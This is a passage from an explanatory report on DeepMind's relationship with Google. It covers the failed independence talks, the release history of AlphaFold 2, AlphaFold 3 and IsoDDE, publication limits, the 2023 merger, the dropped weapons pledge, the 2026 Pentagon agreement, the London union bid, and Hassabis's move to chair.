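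Hassabis, Suleyman and King defended the transfer as a way to take Streams to many more doctors, which was a reasonable argument because a research lab is not well suited to running software in hundreds of hospitals. But Google shut the app down within three years of announcing the transfer. MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* reports that Google chose to focus on Care Studio, a tool for searching health records. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care* explains that the trust's hospitals stopped using Streams at the end of July 2021 because Google planned to close it.

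### What bargaining power DeepMind kept

Google still needed DeepMind's cooperation. Hodson reports that many of the lab's employees felt more loyal to Hassabis and the research than to Google. If they had left, perhaps for Facebook, Google would have kept the lab's code but lost most of the people who could improve it. DeepMind's success also gave Google good publicity. About 280 million people watched DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

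These advantages helped DeepMind keep its London base and research programme, but they were less useful for winning legal independence, because the scientists needed computing power as well as colleagues. Many of DeepMind's best-known systems learned by playing very large numbers of simulated games. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in nine hours in 2017, used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips to generate practice games. Google did not make these chips widely available to rent until 2018.

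DeepMind's scientists could have threatened to move to another large company, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but that would have put them under a new corporate owner. To become independent as a group, they would have needed a backer willing to pay for years of computing and accept little control in return.

The terms of the sale also made leaving expensive, because the founders and early employees would receive some payments, called earn-outs, only if they stayed for a certain time. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the founders' earn-outs by two years. Hodson thought Hassabis was unlikely to leave anyway, since he cared about money mainly as a means to build AGI. Google could rely on that ambition too, because a founder who believes his work depends on a company's computers has a strong reason to stay even on disappointing terms.

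Google benefited from delay because it would still own DeepMind if the talks failed. It could let the negotiations continue without rejecting the plan outright. Meanwhile, research costs rose, and Hoffman's pledge covered a smaller share of them each year. The founders' best chance to obtain lasting protection had been before January 2014, when they could still refuse to sell.

DeepMind's position also depended on a few people. In December 2019 Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive, and Sundar Pichai took over. The same month Suleyman, on leave from DeepMind since the summer, moved to Google. Page had been the founders' most powerful sympathiser, and after he stepped down they had to negotiate with managers who had made them no promises.

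### Why Google refused

The independence talks ended in late April 2021. The Verge, citing Olson's investigation, reports that Google told DeepMind a nonprofit-style structure made no sense given how much money it had put into the lab. By then Google had bought the lab, covered years of its losses and written off £1.1 billion of its debt.

This was a strong argument from Google's point of view. Alphabet's directors are responsible to its shareholders, who had paid for DeepMind and could expect to benefit if its research succeeded. Giving the lab to a body with no owners would have required them to keep paying for it without control and perhaps without the profits. Google's leaders also believed the company's future depended on AI, and an independent DeepMind could have sold its best work to a competitor or refused to let Google use it.

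A partial separation might have answered some of these objections. Google could have kept exclusive commercial rights to DeepMind's work while the nine-member board controlled decisions about AGI. Microsoft later accepted a similar arrangement with OpenAI, but it had never owned OpenAI, so it did not have to give anything up. Google already controlled DeepMind and had the rights to its work, so it would have had to give up some of that control.

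The founders thought DeepMind should be independent no matter who had paid for it, because AGI could affect everyone and a company under pressure to earn profits might use it badly. Google could reply that an unelected board would not necessarily make better decisions, and that governments can regulate a public company. Streams gave some support to both sides. DeepMind had made serious mistakes with patient data while supposedly acting autonomously, but its later safeguards did not prevent Google from taking over the project.

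After the talks ended, Google placed ethical oversight of DeepMind's work with its own Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives. This gave people whose company would profit from the lab's results the final say over how Google used them. DeepMind kept an internal Institutional Review Committee, which oversaw its human rights policy. According to Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, the committee played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

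DeepMind said in 2021 that it had kept its "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. The lab could still choose much of its own research, but it had failed to get a legal right to do so.

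## What DeepMind has published and released under Google

DeepMind never obtained a legal right to publish its work or to decide who could use it, so it needed Google's consent for both. For years Google allowed the lab to share much of its work. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, for free, and millions of people have used the results. Later it withheld the code of AlphaFold 3 for six months. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet set up in 2021 to build on this research, has kept a more accurate successor private.

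### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and many drugs work by fitting into part of it. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from genes, but finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of proteins with known structures at about 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences. Researchers had been trying to calculate the shape from the sequence for more than fifty years.

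Since 1994, researchers who predict protein structures have tested their methods every two years in a blind contest called CASP. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet made public, the teams send in predictions, and assessors score them without knowing who made which. The main score is the average of the percentages of the chain that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the true position. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) A prediction with 70, 90, 96 and 100 percent of its positions inside those limits scores 89. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, report in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that a score of about 20 is little better than chance, and that a prediction scoring above 95 is as accurate as a model built from laboratory data.

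DeepMind first entered CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, in 2018. It ranked first, though it had the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. In 2020 it entered a completely redesigned program, AlphaFold 2, which had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions were below 60. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best team.

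One assessor remarked that the team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's group had X-ray data for a protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so nobody could have known the answer in advance. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, the group solved the structure easily.

AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on evolutionary evidence. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The program records its estimates for every pair of positions and repeatedly corrects them to make them consistent. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. It then places the atoms in space, feeds the result back in for another round, and estimates how reliable each part of the answer is.

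AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 sequences related to a protein. It also predicts a fixed shape, so it doesn't show how a protein folds or how it moves when it meets other molecules. Lupas and colleagues therefore called it the first step on a new path, not the last step towards solving the folding problem.

### How DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away

For seven months after the contest, outsiders knew little about AlphaFold 2 beyond what a conference talk had covered. A University of Washington team led by the biochemist David Baker used the ideas in that talk to build a competing program, RoseTTAFold. The two groups published on the same day in July 2021, and both released their code. DeepMind limited commercial use of AlphaFold 2's trained weights until January 2022.

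DeepMind also ran the program on nearly every known protein. It worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a publicly funded centre near Cambridge, to put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database. Biologists can look up a protein there without knowing how to run the software.

Hassabis explained the decision in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. He said the structures could have been hugely valuable as a private asset, but DeepMind alone could have explored only a small part of their uses. It also seemed right to him to give something back because the lab had trained AlphaFold on public data. Google's executives "totally got that", he said, and he doubted that every company would have agreed. He was praising his employer in public, but the remark also shows that DeepMind needed the executives' agreement.

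The release passes all three tests of research that serves science. DeepMind described its method, released the program and its predictions, and had chosen a question that mattered far outside Google. DeepMind did not release the code for training the model from scratch, so outsiders had to write their own. A group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, did this in a project called OpenFold. The group used its version to show that the method, trained on only one kind of protein structure, could predict the rough form of another.

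*The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) reported that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2. Half of the prize went to Baker for designing new proteins, and the other half went to Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work and has since left DeepMind. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that three million researchers use AlphaFold "pretty much every day", which is probably an exaggeration. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) counted about 4.5 million users of the website since it opened, but that total doesn't show how many use it daily.

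The free AlphaFold database also needs upkeep. DeepMind based its predictions on protein sequences as they were known in April 2021, and biologists have since corrected many of those sequences. In *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human structures, about 3 percent, conflicted with the official sequences by June 2025. DeepMind and the institute updated the database that autumn, after letting it fall several years behind.

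### What Google supplied

One final training run of AlphaFold 2 would have cost an outside customer about $34,000. It used 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about eleven days, or roughly 34,000 core-hours, and Google rented out the same chips for about $1 per core-hour. The team trained five versions, plus an earlier model that generated extra training data. If each took as long, the total would be about $200,000, which a well-funded university group could have paid.

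Google's larger contributions to AlphaFold were salaries, time and room for failed experiments. Hassabis says the project began as soon as the team returned from AlphaGo's victory in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaFold still had no product to sell when it won the 2020 CASP contest in protein structure prediction, and DeepMind as a whole lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year for much of that time. Building the database of predicted structures took more computing than training the model. By Jumper and colleagues' timings, one graphics chip needs about a minute to predict the structure of a medium-sized protein, so 200 million proteins would take over three million hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the computing for the database, which DeepMind released for free, would have cost about $7 million.

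Nobody can know what an independent DeepMind would have done. Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since he was a student, so the lab might well have tried it. But it might have run out of money before 2020, or taken money from investors who wanted it to sell the predictions to drug companies. With a rich donor, it might have given away even more. Baker's group came close to matching DeepMind's program within months on a university's resources, which suggests that someone would eventually have built a good one. But the group already knew that DeepMind had succeeded and roughly how.

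### AlphaFold 3 and the protest

Drug designers need to know how a protein fits together with other molecules, including possible drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts this. AlphaFold 3 clearly beat the standard software at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, even though that software had been given information about the answer. About a fifth of the named team came from Isomorphic Labs, and most of the rest came from DeepMind.

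*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 with pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the method that a computer can't run. Outsiders could use the program only through a website, at first limited to ten predictions a day. The site accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so researchers could not try a new drug candidate on it. Isomorphic Labs was already using the program to design drugs, according to its *Rational drug design with AlphaFold 3*.

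Within days of the AlphaFold 3 paper's publication, Wankowicz, Beltrao and other structural biologists wrote to *Nature* in protest. Their letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, argued that nobody could test one of the paper's central claims and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would waste months. One of the signatories, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. After more than 500 people had signed, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. By the end of May the letter had over 1,000 signatures, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

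*Nature* and DeepMind gave different reasons for the missing code. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal weighs several factors in such decisions, including the risk that someone could use the research to make biological weapons. But Jumper said that DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed this risk. Johnson's *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (2024) quotes DeepMind's head of science, Pushmeet Kohli, as saying that the lab had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Johnson points out that DeepMind openly cited concern about misuse when it withheld part of a 2023 model that predicts harmful genetic mutations.

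DeepMind's defenders could reply that companies have no duty to publish, and that a paper with pseudocode is much better for science than a trade secret. *Nature* made a similar argument in an editorial, noting that private companies fund most of the world's research and often don't publish it. The critics mostly accepted the company's right to sell its work, but objected that it was getting the prestige of a scientific journal without meeting the standard the journal sets for university researchers.

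DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code in November 2024. Anyone could download it for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the trained weights, and only on request, according to a *Nature* report reproduced in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. By then outside groups were rebuilding the program from the paper. AI models based on AlphaFold 3 have since come close to matching it, and some have added abilities it lacks, as Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports. So the paper gave others knowledge they could use, though using it took more time and work than if DeepMind had released the code with it.

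Isomorphic released even less about IsoDDE, a system it announced in February 2026 in a 27-page report that gives little idea of how it works. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal the method. The company has contracts with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions. AlQuraishi called the system a major advance but complained that "we know nothing of the details".

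| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | IsoDDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in full | July 2021 | May 2024 | February 2026 |
| Description of the method | Detailed paper | Detailed paper with pseudocode | Report with few details |
| Code | Released with the paper | Released six months later | Not released |
| Trained weights | Free to download | For academics, on request | Not released |
| Commercial use by outsiders | Allowed since 2022 | Not allowed | Through partnerships |

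Hassabis, who founded Isomorphic while running DeepMind, hopes its profits will fund drugs for diseases of poor countries, with no need for a financial return. If that happens, the secrecy might do more good than a free program would have. But Isomorphic would first have to succeed and then choose to spend the money that way. When AlphaFold 3 appeared, the chemist Derek Lowe warned that a good structure does not show whether a drug will be safe or will survive in the bloodstream.

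### Tighter rules for papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind reportedly now delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

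Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". The transformer is the neural-network design that Google researchers outside DeepMind published in 2017 and OpenAI then used to build GPT. From Google's point of view, that paper is the best argument for the new rules, because it helped a competitor threaten Google's main business. But the ideas also spread beyond chatbots. AlphaFold 2, for example, uses attention, the transformer's central technique.

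Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. This did not contradict the report of a delay, whose length the sources specified. Seven people can reliably describe a rule, but they are too small a part of a lab with thousands of staff to show how often managers use it.

A six-month wait delays outsiders, but they eventually get the result. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the scientists also said DeepMind had held back work that made Google's own models look weaker, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Holding back such work could do more lasting damage than a delay. Suppose a lab compares its model with a competitor's in ten tests, wins six and loses four. If it publishes only the six wins, each paper may be accurate, but someone who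 reads all six will think that the model always wins.

Counting DeepMind's papers is not enough to determine how much has changed. A six-month publication delay lowers the count only at first, because the delayed papers then appear at the normal rate. A lab could also publish just as many papers while withholding the few that competitors most want. The 2023 merger with Google Brain also makes the totals harder to compare, because it added hundreds of researchers who had previously published under another name.

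DeepMind was already disclosing less about its language models before the report. Its detailed 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after the model trained for it, showed that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, a finding competitors could use immediately. When Google launched Gemini, its main family of AI models, in December 2023, the technical report did not give the size of the larger models or the exact data used to train them. Gemini has since become the lab's priority, and by August 2026 it had fallen behind the best American models, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Google does release Gemma, a family of smaller models, for anyone to download.

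Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he would have preferred to develop general AI at an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to split off specialised tools such as AlphaFold along the way. He thought this might have taken ten years longer. He said chatbots ended that possibility by turning the research into a product that companies could improve with money and engineering.

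### Weather forecasts

DeepMind's weather research has stayed much more open. In 2023 it published GraphCast, a model trained on about four decades of past weather. GraphCast could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine, and it beat the leading conventional forecast on 90 percent of the measures the team tested. DeepMind released the code and the trained weights, but limited the weights to non-commercial use. As with AlphaFold, publicly funded scientists had produced the training data, in this case at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

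In August 2026, more than a year after the Financial Times report, *Nature* published DeepMind's hurricane model. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to the news agency AFP. The US National Hurricane Center, which has used AI models since June 2025, ranks it among its best tools. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry. It predicted their strength about as well as the official forecasts did. These results cover only part of one season, but live forecasting is a harder test than a benchmark because nobody yet knows where the storm will go.

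Outsiders can also check a hurricane forecast without seeing any code by waiting five days, but they could not check AlphaFold 3's predictions about new drugs while its website did not let users generate them.

Google has some commercial interest in weather forecasting, since it offers forecasts from its newer weather models to cloud customers, but this business is tiny compared with Gemini. Google also gains from a public agency's use of the model, which brings good publicity and gives DeepMind's researchers expert criticism.

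### Research for Google's own use

Some of DeepMind's work served Google from the start. In 2016 the lab reported that its software had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40 percent. The software learned from past sensor readings how temperatures, pumps and fans affected energy use, and recommended better settings. DeepMind also reported a 15 percent cut in all energy used for purposes other than computing. If a data centre uses 100 units of electricity for its computers and 12 for everything else, that cut lowers its total use by only about 2 percent.

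That saving is still worth a lot of money to a company with Google's electricity bill, but outsiders could not check it because DeepMind announced the result in a blog post without the data or code. In 2022 its researchers published a detailed paper on a similar system for commercial buildings, which cut energy use by about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at another.

WaveNet, DeepMind's speech program, went into a Google product and was also useful to other scientists. Older systems joined recorded fragments of speech or used simplified models of the voice, while WaveNet generated the sound wave itself, one sample at a time. When listeners rated American English speech from one to five, WaveNet scored 4.21, about halfway between Google's best existing system at 3.86 and a human recording at 4.55. DeepMind published the method in September 2016. The first version was too slow for a product,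 but by October 2017 a version a thousand times faster was providing voices for the Google Assistant. DeepMind kept its code and Google's voice recordings private, but outside programmers wrote their own versions from the paper.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to write programs and selects the best ones with automatic tests. DeepMind reported that one result, a better way of assigning jobs to machines, had freed 0.7 percent of the computing power in Google's data centres. A 0.7 percent saving on the roughly $200 billion Alphabet expects to invest in 2026 would be $1.4 billion, but the true saving would be smaller because part of that money goes into buildings. DeepMind published some of the mathematical results and a paper on the method, but not the code.

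### Does commercial value explain what stayed open?

DeepMind's choices about what to release depend on more than commercial value. AlphaFold 2 was valuable to drug companies, but DeepMind gave it away. AlphaZero, its chess and Go program, had almost no commercial value, but DeepMind published the method without releasing the program, so volunteers had to rebuild it. The lab has also withheld material for safety reasons, as it did with its 2023 model of genetic mutations.

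Whether another part of Alphabet is selling the same thing matters more. When DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, Isomorphic had not yet launched. By 2024 Isomorphic was designing drugs with AlphaFold 3, and free access would have helped its competitors. The papers DeepMind delays concern generative AI, which Google sells through Gemini. Meta similarly gave Llama away when it had no plans to sell it, and became more cautious once it had such plans.

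WaveNet does not fit this explanation well, because Google already had speech products when DeepMind published it. Google faced less competition in AI at the time and published more freely, so the overall level of competition probably mattered too. But DeepMind still published its hurricane model in 2026, so tougher competition has not stopped all publication. The lab has become more secretive mainly where Google is competing for customers.

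This pattern leaves a large area of science open, but that area can change with Google's commercial interests, even if the research stays the same. The early AlphaFold team did not need to persuade Google to give up a drug business, because Google didn't have one. If Google's weather forecasts became an important source of revenue, the next hurricane model might come with the same restrictions as AlphaFold 3.

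## Who directs Google DeepMind since the 2023 merger

After Google ended the independence talks in April 2021, DeepMind still ran its research separately from Google Brain. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it harder to justify paying for two labs that worked on similar problems. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai announced that the two labs would merge into Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described this as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

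### One lab, with Gemini as its main project

Pichai made Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, chief executive of the merged lab, which put him in charge of Google's Brain team as well. Jeff Dean, who had helped to found Brain, became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Dean would lead the company's most important technical projects in AI. The first was a series of models that could handle images and sound as well as text, which became Gemini. Dean therefore reported to Pichai while leading the lab's largest project, even though Hassabis ran the lab.

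In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) asked staff to move faster, simplify decisions and work closely with Google's product teams. He also set up a Scientific Board to oversee the lab's research, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at DeepMind since its early days. The board's members came from inside the company, and it had none of the legal powers DeepMind had once wanted for its nine-member board.

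Hassabis presented the merger as something he wanted, and he may well have meant it, since it gave him more researchers and more computers. But Google owned both labs and did not need his agreement. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* suggested at the time that the merger might end DeepMind's existence as an independent unit. Alphabet had already stopped counting DeepMind among its Other Bets from the beginning of 2023 and moved the lab's costs to the Alphabet-level line, because the lab was working more closely with the rest of the company.

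Google then brought more of its model-building into the lab. In April 2024 it moved the teams that built large models elsewhere in the company into Google DeepMind to put the work needing the most computing in one place, as it explained in *Building for our AI future*. The team behind the Gemini app followed that October, according to Google's *The AI opportunity*. Google has not published how many of DeepMind's original scientists changed projects.

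### What DeepMind gained and gave up

The lab gained access to far more computing power, but that doesn't necessarily mean its scientists had more to use as they liked. Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips and its scientists decide how to use all of them. After a merger it has 100,000, but the company reserves 85,000 for its main model. The scientists can then freely use only 15,000, a quarter fewer than before. If the company reserved 70,000 instead, they would have 30,000, more than before. Google doesn't publish this split, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

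Like FAIR at Meta, DeepMind once had little say over its parent company's products. Now it trains the models behind Google's search answers and cloud services, and it runs the Gemini app. Search and its advertising stayed under other managers.

In return, the lab took on Google's commercial priorities. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while competitors were improving their models' ability to write software. Three engineers blamed this neglect of coding for later delays to Gemini. If the first engineer is right, defending search advertising influenced what the lab worked on and caused Google to fall behind in a field it should have cared about. But this is one anonymous person's explanation, given after the competitors had succeeded.

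In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, also Google's chief AI architect, responsible for getting the lab's models into products faster. According to Reuters (2025), Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California and report directly to Pichai in the new post, while still reporting to Hassabis in the old one. Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* describes Kavukcuoglu briefing colleagues across Google on what future models would probably be able to do. Such briefings are useful to product managers, and they also made Kavukcuoglu a link between the lab and the rest of Google that did not go through Hassabis.

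### The end of the pledge on weapons

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and made a wider promise, publishing principles that said it would "not pursue" AI for weapons, according to Quartz, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

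Google removed these commitments in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, a statement Hassabis co-signed, the company argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on goals including national security. It promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and to assess whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks".

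The old principles ruled out certain uses, so an employee could object to a weapons project by pointing to the list. Under the new ones, a Google manager has to weigh the benefits against the risks. Google could have kept the ban on weapons and still allowed armies to use AI for translation, logistics and defence against hackers, the uses it can cite to argue that the 2018 ban was too crude.

Hassabis demanded limits on military use when he sold DeepMind, and eleven years later he signed the statement that dropped them. It is therefore difficult to say that Google imposed the change on an unwilling lab. He may have changed his mind as the international situation changed, but an executive who disagreed would also have found it hard to say so.

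### The Pentagon agreement

On 27 April 2026, more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse a classified AI agreement with the US Department of Defense. A report that Google had already signed one appeared within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter soon had more than 580 signatures, including those of senior DeepMind researchers, and one researcher later put the total at around a thousand.

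The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), it also says that Google's technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" two uses that worried staff, mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Google also agreed to adjust Gemini's safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full control over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought Google's terms were looser than OpenAI's, but pointed out that OpenAI had published only a small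 part of its contract.

Much therefore depends on what is lawful. For example, American agencies can legally buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. With enough of that data, an agency could use a model to build a detailed picture of many people's lives without a warrant. Staff who object to this want the contract to forbid it even though it is legal.

Google's spokeswoman said the company was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies, and that it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. After Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products, and Google could expect similar treatment if it also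 refused. Supporters of the agreement can also argue that an elected government, answerable to courts, has a better claim to decide how an army uses software than the people who wrote it.

Some evidence suggests that Google's internal checks still have an effect. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But Google's managers run the review, and there is no public evidence that the staff who signed the letter took part in it.

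The 2026 protest failed, unlike the one in 2018. Part of the reason is size, since thousands signed in 2018, when Google's workforce was much smaller. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees in 2026 hadn't heard of the agreement because Google had not announced the negotiations internally. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder, and that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry. The work was also different, because Google could drop Maven without changing anything else it sold, while most of its AI business depends on Gemini.

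Alex Turner, a scientist on DeepMind's AI safety team, spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and sought Jeff Dean's help. He resigned in June. This shows that a DeepMind scientist could take an objection to one of the company's most senior people, but not that the objection had any effect.

### The union bid

Some of the lab's London staff had been organising since Google changed its principles. In early May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid. Nolan (2026) notes in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted, so the figure shows the union members' determination but very little about other employees' views.

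The unions wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the 2018 pledge. They also wanted an independent ethics body, which DeepMind's founders had also wanted twelve years earlier, and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. The right of refusal would be hard to apply to Gemini. An engineer who improves the model's accuracy on long documents helps lawyers, students and military analysts, and cannot refuse to help only the analysts. The right would work better for people asked to adapt the model for a particular customer.

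On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily, but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can require an employer to recognise a union, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, quotes a CWU official saying that management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to employees on both sides.

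Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, an article sympathetic to the union, says it would represent 1,200 staff, while WIRED's figure is about 1,000. To win, the union needs more votes for than against. The organisers hope that over half the staff will vote. If exactly 600 of 1,200 did, the union could win the legal right to bargain with 301 votes, about a quarter of the staff.

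But winning recognition might not give staff a say over military contracts. Google argues that bargaining would cover only matters such as hours and holiday, not which contracts the company signs, and British law largely supports this. If the committee orders recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. Strike law protects disputes about employees' own terms and duties, so a strike called mainly to end a contract with a foreign army could be unlawful. The union's best route would be to use its bargaining power over pay and hours to get a voluntary agreement on other matters.

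Its strength comes mainly from how hard DeepMind's researchers are to replace, and Steinhorn reports that the lab has avoided layoffs for years. Staff have already won one concession this way. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over the lab's military contracts. She also made public her employment contract, which barred her from making negative statements about DeepMind for the rest of her life. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration in London over such terms. According to Steinhorn, the company is now considering amending them, including for people who have already signed.

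Beyond the military dispute, a ban on employees criticising the lab, even after they leave, would make it harder for outsiders to learn whether managers are steering its research or holding back papers. Liguori says she found no other leading lab with a clause this restrictive.

Staff can therefore embarrass Google, and sometimes get it to change course, but they have no right to be consulted about how it uses their work. Publicity helped them in the dispute over their contracts, where Google had little to lose by giving way, but it has not changed the company's position on the Pentagon agreement, where Google had much more to lose.

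### Hassabis steps back

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, and nobody replaced him in that post. He became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, with responsibility for Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

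In the part of the memo quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026), Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". A company's chair usually leads the board that can dismiss its chief executive, but Google has described no such power for Hassabis. He is to advise Kavukcuoglu and work with Pichai on strategy, so how much influence he keeps depends on whether they want his advice.

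*Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) notes that Google did not link the change to its difficulties with Gemini. The company had presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised it for June, but still had not released it in August. Its best available model ranked behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab on the index kept by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the primary focus was the "clearest possible path" to delivering the company's plans for Gemini, according to Axios.

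Hassabis may have handed over much of the daily work before August. An engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walking around the Gemini area, but that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was closely involved. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. Brin's work on Gemini, the lab's main project, also matters because he and Larry Page together still hold most of Alphabet's votes and so ultimately control the company.

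### Why researchers left

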